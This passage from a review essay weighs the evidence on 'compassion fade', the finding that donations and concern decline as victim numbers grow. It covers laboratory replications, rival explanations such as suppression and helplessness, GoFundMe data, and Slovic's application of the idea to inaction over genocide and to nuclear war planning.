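The samples in the meta-analysis averaged only about 140 people, so publication bias could have inflated the pooled result. Several later or larger studies have found no decline. *The elusive power of the individual victim*, by Hart and colleagues, reports two studies comparing appeals for one victim with appeals for many, and neither found a significant difference. Majumder and colleagues list other studies, including one in which three adults attracted more help than one and another in which people felt more compassion for eight children than for one. In a study by Moche and colleagues, Swedish participants said they would give more to a single victim, but their actual donations showed no such effect. Majumder and colleagues set out to collect mixed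 findings, so their list does not show how common such findings are.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between donors. In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, Ezra Markowitz and colleagues found compassion fade for non-human victims, but only among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists. Perhaps people who already care about a cause rely less on their immediate reaction to a picture. A study's average effect could then be weak or absent, depending on who takes part.

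A virtual-reality experiment also found a decline for animals. In *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors*, participants gave $2.90 after seeing one sea turtle in danger and $1.86 after seeing seven. This adds little evidence that concern declines as the number of victims grows, because the study had only about 60 participants and only two of its six outcomes differed significantly.

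### Seeing one appeal or several

In nearly all these experiments, each person saw a single appeal. Kogut and Ritov also had some students choose between two appeals. Students who saw only one appeal gave 9.50 shekels to a single sick child and 5.60 to a group of seven. About a third of the 62 students who had to choose between the child and the group gave nothing, but the preference reversed among those who gave, with 69% choosing the group.

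Another group of students could give to both appeals. On average they gave slightly more to the seven children than to the single child, 3.04 shekels against 2.45, but the difference was not reliable. More than half of those who gave anything split their money equally between the two appeals, so the single child received seven times as much from them as each of the seven. Students who saw both appeals also gave less in total than the average of 9.50 shekels given when the single child appeared alone. They gave an average of 5.49 shekels when they could give to both and 7.58 when they had to choose.

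Other studies found that comparison makes people more sensitive to number. *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) cites an experiment in which people offered twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100 when they saw both options, but no more when they saw only one. Meier also describes work by Garinther and colleagues, whose participants gave more to larger groups when they saw several appeals, together or one after another.

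The students in Västfjäll and colleagues' facial-muscle experiment also saw appeals for one, two and eight children, yet they gave less to the larger groups. The design may have discouraged comparison, because students saw eight appeals in a row for the same number of children and had a new 70 kronor for each block, so they never had to divide money between one child and eight. But Garinther and colleagues found the opposite result even with consecutive appeals, so showing people several group sizes evidently does not always reverse the effect. Whether people see one group size or several also cannot explain the failed replication, in which each person saw only one appeal and people still offered about as much for eight children as for one.

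Meier looked for the reversal on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors browse a grid of appeals. Meier used software to count the people in the main photographs of 64,024 projects in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, and compared projects in the same category with similar descriptions. Among projects showing at most twelve people, each additional person was associated with about $25 more in donations in most of the analyses. The average project raised $4,390, so this is an increase of about 0.6%. The results for all projects were more mixed, but none of the 256 main estimates showed a significant negative effect.

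The relationship was also curved. ERNOP (2025), a European network of philanthropy researchers, reports in a summary of Meier's work that giving peaked at six people and then declined. Slovic's falling curve peaks at one. The exact position of Meier's peak is somewhat uncertain because the working paper used a quadratic formula, and any quadratic curve that flattens must eventually turn down.

These are real donations, and more of them than a laboratory study could collect, but they are not a clean test of compassion fade. Many donors follow a link from a friend and never see competing appeals. A photograph of five people may also attract donations from the friends of all five. Meier controlled for how often people shared each project on social media. The estimated effect was larger without that control and two similar ones, which suggests that social networks could explain part of it.

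Most importantly, the people in a photograph are not necessarily the people who need help. A picture of a sick child with two parents and a sister shows four people, only one of whom is sick. Meier advises fundraisers to show a sick child with the whole family. Västfjäll and colleagues found no decline when the group was a family, so if many of the GoFundMe photographs of larger groups show families, the two sets of results may not conflict.

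## Slovic's explanation of inaction over genocide, and rival explanations

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed about 800,000 people in 100 days. Two weeks into the killing, the United Nations Security Council cut its peacekeeping force there from 2,500 to 270. The force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, believed that 5,500 reinforcements could have saved tens of thousands of lives. In his 2007 paper, Slovic looks to the psychology of feeling to explain why caring people and their governments keep ignoring mass murder.

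### From attention to action

Slovic argues that people help when they feel something for the victims, and that this feeling depends on attention and mental images. One child with a face and a name holds attention and is easy to picture. A group holds attention less well, and a number like 800,000 produces hardly any image. People can therefore know about a genocide and feel almost nothing.

Slovic doubts that deliberate thought usually corrects this, even though anyone who stops to think will agree that 800,000 deaths are far worse than one. He follows the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral judgements begin with an immediate feeling of approval or disapproval, and Daniel Kahneman, who thinks people check such feelings only loosely. Slovic adds that these feelings evolved to protect small groups from dangers they could see. He concludes that if moral intuition fails when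 the victims are many and far away, laws and institutions must compel governments to act.

Slovic's main contemporary example was Darfur, a region of Sudan where government-backed militias were killing civilians. In 2004, the nightly news on the American networks covered the genocide for a total of 18 minutes on ABC, five on NBC and three on CBS. Slovic wanted journalists to report it more vividly, but he did not think this would be enough, because feelings are hard to sustain and tend to favour individual victims and sensational stories.

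In *Can International Law Stop Genocide When Our Moral Intuitions Fail Us?* (2009), a draft for a colloquium on international law, Slovic gives a further reason for doubt. He describes how thoroughly people had documented the atrocities in Darfur. Google Earth had satellite pictures of burning villages, and Brian Steidle, a former marine captain, came home with hundreds of photographs of atrocities. Steidle was convinced that governments would send troops once the public saw the photographs, but no serious movement for intervention followed.

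This is awkward for a theory in which missing images are a large part of the problem. Slovic can reply that pictures on a website do not help if few people look at them, and the television figures suggest that few did. But if few people looked, Darfur cannot show whether they would have remained numb had they paid attention.

### Beyond eight children

Slovic's falling curve is a conjecture. It extends far beyond the experiments, which used groups of up to eight children, and he does not say at what number concern collapses. He writes that his account "clearly needs further testing and development", particularly on how images, feelings and sensitivity to numbers are related.

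The experiments reveal little about how people respond to very large numbers of victims, because rough extrapolations from them give widely different results. These extrapolations assume that giving follows the power formula V(N) = V(1) × N^β from one victim to 800,000. In the facial-muscle experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues, gifts fell from 24.9 kronor for one child to 21.3 for eight, which gives an exponent of about −0.08. At that rate, the gift for 800,000 victims would be 36% of the gift for one. Students in Kogut and Ritov's experiment gave 10.71 shekels to one sick child and 5.03 to eight, which gives an exponent of about −0.36 and a gift for 800,000 victims of less than 1% of the gift for one. There is no good reason to expect either trend to continue that far.

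### Limited capacity or suppressed emotion

Slovic argues that concern declines because people have a limited capacity for feeling, so a group never produces as much emotion as an individual does. In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Cameron and Payne propose instead that people could feel more for a group but stop themselves because they expect the feeling to be burdensome. In a preliminary study with 61 students, people did expect helping eight children from Darfur to cost more than helping one (4.47 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale).

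Cameron and Payne then showed 120 students either one child or eight, with names, ages and photographs. Half the students learned in advance that the researchers would ask how much they were willing to donate. Students without this warning felt more compassion for eight children than for one (p = .05). Warned students felt slightly more compassion for the single child, but this difference was not reliable (p = .28). The warning lowered compassion for the eight children and made no clear difference to compassion for one. The experiment supports the idea that people feel less for groups when they expect to be asked for a donation, but it does not demonstrate compassion fade.

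In the next experiment, 60 students saw one, four or eight children and moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt. They also filled in a questionnaire about how well they control their emotions. Students who were good at controlling their emotions were less upset by larger groups, while those who were bad at it showed no reliable difference. The gap became statistically reliable only after about 30 seconds. Feelings for the larger groups did not rise and then drop, so Cameron and Payne conclude that people stop the emotion before it develops.

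For a more direct test, they told some students in a new group of 112 to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. Students told to stay detached were more upset about one child than about eight (p = .05). The other students showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not reliable (p = .10). The instructions changed how the gap developed over the minute (p = .03). The theory depends most on detachment reducing feelings for the eight children, but telling students to stay detached did not reliably do this (p = .32).

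Across the three experiments, the average difference in favour of one child was 0.79 standardised units where Cameron and Payne expected a decline and −0.08 where they did not. This large contrast summarises the same small experiments, so it is not additional evidence.

### The 2022 re-examination

Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the experiment on expected donations with 1,177 Americans online. Slovic and Västfjäll, whose explanation competes with Cameron and Payne's, were co-authors. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been warned that they would be asked to donate (partial eta squared .020). The warning did not change the effect of number on compassion (p = .91), hypothetical donations or mood.

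The warning may have been too weak. About 67% of the people who received it expected a request for money, but so did 59% of those who did not receive it, probably because photographs of suffering children look like a charity appeal. Hagman and colleagues therefore also compared people by what they said they had expected. Those who expected a request felt slightly more compassion, and the number of children still had the same effect in both groups. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, and compassionate people may be more likely to think about donating, but the result does not support the suppression theory.

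There is another problem for the theory in a footnote. Some participants also answered a short version of the questionnaire on controlling emotions, and their skill at controlling them made no difference to how they responded to one child or eight. This was not an exact repeat of the second experiment, because they rated their compassion only once and did not use a slider. Hagman and colleagues say that their results do not refute the whole theory, and that limited capacity and suppression could both contribute. But their results do not support limited capacity either. If a group cannot produce as much feeling as an individual, eight children should not have produced more than one.

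Västfjäll and colleagues had raised a different objection in 2014. In their experiments, only positive feeling declined, and negative feeling did not predict donations. If people were suppressing distress, their negative feeling should have changed too. Cameron and Payne's findings suggest a possible answer, that suppressing one emotion may dull others. Among students who saw eight children, those told to stay detached reported less intense emotion of all kinds (4.36 against 4.97).

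The two theories lead to nearly opposite remedies. Slovic wants deliberate reasoning to make up for weak feelings. Cameron and Payne suspect that deliberation helps people suppress compassion, and suggest encouraging them to trust their first emotional response. The Rokia experiments give some reason to doubt that reasoning helps, since analytical thinking reduced gifts to Rokia without increasing gifts to the statistical victims. This doubt applies less to binding laws, which do not require anyone to reason well during a crisis.

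### The belief that one can help

Daniel Lim and David DeSteno, psychologists at Northeastern University, think people turn away from mass suffering because they feel unable to do anything about it. In a study described in *Unlocking compassion in the face of mass suffering* (Callahan, 2019), they asked 82 people to read about the war in Darfur and look at a photograph of either one child or eight. People who had faced more hardship, such as illness, violence or bereavement, felt more compassion for eight children than for one, while people who had faced little did not.

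In a follow-up experiment, people who had been through more hardship were also more likely to believe they could help. Lim and DeSteno then led half of a new group to believe they had a personality trait that made them effective helpers. These people felt more compassion for eight children, even if they had suffered little themselves. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *How Life Adversity Can Make Us Resistant to Psychic Numbing* (2019), this belief raised their compassion to the level of people who had suffered more but had not been led to believe they had the trait.

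The effect Lim and DeSteno removed was scope insensitivity, since people with little hardship felt about the same for one child as for eight. Their explanation also resembles Cameron and Payne's. DeSteno says that people who feel helpless "try not to let ourselves feel anything", which means they suppress their feelings because helping seems futile, not because of the expense.

Other evidence on this belief is mixed. The students in Cameron and Payne's study thought help would be about as effective for eight children as for one. Perceived impact mattered more in the meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues than in the experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues.

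The remedy is to show people that they can make a difference. Young, a writer for the British Psychological Society, reports Lim and DeSteno's suggestion that people could build this belief by volunteering in disaster relief or with terminally ill people. Charities can sensibly apply the remedy by telling donors what a gift achieves. It is harder to apply to genocide, because an individual who feels unable to stop an army is usually right and can at most put pressure on a government.

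### From citizens to governments

Slovic argues that American presidents have been able to ignore mass murder because voters were too indifferent to punish them for it. He cites the journalist Samantha Power, who found that no president had ever suffered politically for failing to respond to genocide. The donation experiments cannot show that voters would have demanded action if the victims had been fewer, or that governments would have listened.

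Slovic acknowledges that intervention carries political and physical risks. But he argues that fear of losing soldiers cannot fully explain the inaction, since the United States did not even take fairly safe steps such as bombing the radio stations that were directing the killers in Rwanda. He also argues that because outsiders have repeatedly failed to act, even though each genocide has its own political circumstances, the failures suggest a common cause in human nature.

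But political motives also recur. When Saddam Hussein's government was destroying Iraq's rural Kurdish population, the Reagan administration sided with Saddam, and Slovic himself attributes this to special interests, profit and political concerns. Permanent members of the Security Council blocked or weakened resolutions on Darfur. Governments that stand to gain from a murderous regime, or to lose by opposing it, would have a reason not to act even if their citizens felt every death. Repeated inaction is therefore weak evidence for Slovic's explanation over a political one. His more modest claim, that numbness allows "politics to trump morality", is more plausible but harder to test.

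### The tsunami

The response to the December 2004 South Asian tsunami is an obvious counterexample to a collapse of concern. The victims were numerous and far from most donors, yet private donations exceeded $1 billion. Slovic himself cites the case as evidence that people also care about victims who live far away or look different from them. He attributes the response to vivid images and individual stories.

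In their 2014 reply, which uses Hurricane Katrina as an example, Västfjäll and colleagues argue that natural disasters are sudden and heavily reported, and also last long enough for people to understand how serious the suffering is. They add that donations after Katrina were small compared with its economic costs of more than $250 billion.

The comparison with costs is not very informative, because it shows that donors covered under 2% of the damage but not whether they would have given more after a smaller storm. The rest of the reply doesn't separate natural disasters from genocides very well either. The Rwandan genocide was sudden and lasted 100 days. The one in Darfur was in its seventh year by the time of Slovic's 2009 draft, so people had plenty of time to think about it.

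Differences in news coverage are a more convincing explanation. By 2015, almost five years of war in Syria had killed hundreds of thousands of people. That year, a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee lying dead on a Turkish beach, prompted people to give £250,000 in a day to a group that rescues migrants at sea. This supports Slovic's view that images matter, but it also suggests that a large death toll does not prevent people from caring if they see something that moves them.

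Disasters and genocides also differ in what it takes to help. After a tsunami, people can send money without anyone trying to stop them, but ending a genocide usually means confronting the people carrying it out. Inaction over genocide therefore does not show that the public feels nothing, and its generosity after disasters does not show that it would support intervention.

### Security and the prominence effect

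Slovic later added an explanation that applies directly to leaders, called the prominence effect. When a decision involves conflicting goals, people often let the most prominent one decide instead of weighing them all. In *Valuing life*, Slovic compares this to voters who choose a candidate on a single issue. Leaders may sincerely promise to protect people from genocide, but when they have to decide, they focus on security and leave the lives out. Numbness makes this easier, because leaders who feel little about those lives give more weight to immediate physical, financial or political losses.

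This improves on the 2007 argument because it explains how leaders can mean "never again" and still do nothing. However, a leader who cares more about national security than about foreign lives would make the same choices. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need evidence that leaders choose security even when they judge, on reflection, that the lives matter as much or more, and the historical examples do not provide it.

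### Laws that compel action

The prominence effect strengthens the case for deciding in advance how to respond to genocide, before security concerns can dominate the decision. The Genocide Convention, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, was supposed to serve this purpose. The United States took 40 years to ratify it, in a weakened form, and only after Senator William Proxmire had made 3,211 speeches in its favour.

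In September 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell said that genocide had taken place in Darfur and might still be continuing, but that "no new action is dictated by this determination". His statement followed a careful survey of the atrocities, so ignorance does not explain the inaction, and the Genocide Convention did not require him to do more than name the crime. In 2005 the United Nations endorsed the principle of a responsibility to protect, but this did not overcome the obstruction in the Security Council.

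Slovic concludes that the world needs stronger legal mechanisms. But governments would have to write, ratify and enforce them, and the same governments have avoided their existing obligations. A binding duty could help leaders who want to act but become distracted or numb, though it would have much less effect on those who have decided that intervention is against their interests.

### The language of death in the news

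Slovic and three colleagues, including Bhatia and Walasek, also looked for numbing outside the laboratory in *The More Who Die, the Less We Care* (2020). They used software to find texts that mention a death toll, collecting 16,152 New York Times articles, 80,912 articles from other online news and 21,214 Reddit comments. They measured how positive or negative each text was by averaging ratings that other people had given to its individual words, on a scale from 1 to 9.

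In both sets of news articles, the language was most negative when 10 to 99 people had died and least negative when the toll was 1,000 or more. Reddit comments showed no such pattern in the main analysis, but did when the researchers counted only phrases that explicitly mentioned people dying. In all three sources, the language became less intense as the number of deaths grew. Words associated with anger and fear generally became less common, while words associated with disgust tended to become more common and those associated with sadness showed no consistent trend.

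The effects are tiny. After controlling for the type of event, such as war or earthquake, the language used for a million deaths was more positive than the language used for one death by about 0.04 points in the New York Times and 0.06 in other news. These differences are statistically reliable because the analysis covered so many articles.

It is also unclear what the difference means. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that word ratings do not directly measure a writer's feelings, and that editorial rules influence how journalists write. An article about a single murder may describe the violence in detail, while one about a famine may be mostly about aid and negotiations, which involve more pleasant words. Bhatia and colleagues found that news about very large death tolls uses slightly milder language. This milder language could contribute to readers' numbness or result from writers' numbness,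 but the study did not measure how readers felt or whether anyone helped.

### Planning for nuclear war

Slovic turned to the subject of nuclear weapons after hearing from Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked with American nuclear strategists in the 1960s and wondered whether psychic numbing was relevant to them. In *Valuing life*, Slovic says that it was, and that the history of warfare supports the laboratory findings.

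One of his examples is General Curtis LeMay, who directed the firebombing of 63 Japanese cities in the Second World War. The attacks killed 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night. LeMay later said that killing Japanese people had not bothered him much and that his concern was getting the war over. This fits the prominence effect, since he seems to have let a single goal outweigh everything else. It is poor evidence that large numbers cause numbing, because nothing in the remark suggests that LeMay would have been more troubled by a few enemy deaths than by many.

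Ellsberg's account of the war plans is more relevant. In 1955, American planners expected a war against the Soviet bloc to kill about 15 million people. By 1961 they expected more than 200 million deaths, because hydrogen bombs had replaced atomic bombs against the same targets. Ellsberg says nobody had judged the extra deaths necessary. The new bombs were cheaper and more powerful, and the planners accepted the deaths they would cause. Ellsberg later learned of plans that would kill more than 600 million people in the Soviet Union and China, and thought of them as "a hundred Holocausts".

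If Ellsberg is right, the expected death toll rose from 15 million to 200 million and nobody treated the increase as a reason to reconsider. That looks like scope insensitivity, though in an organisation with its own routines and rivalries, and it could have happened without anyone caring less about the larger toll than the smaller one.
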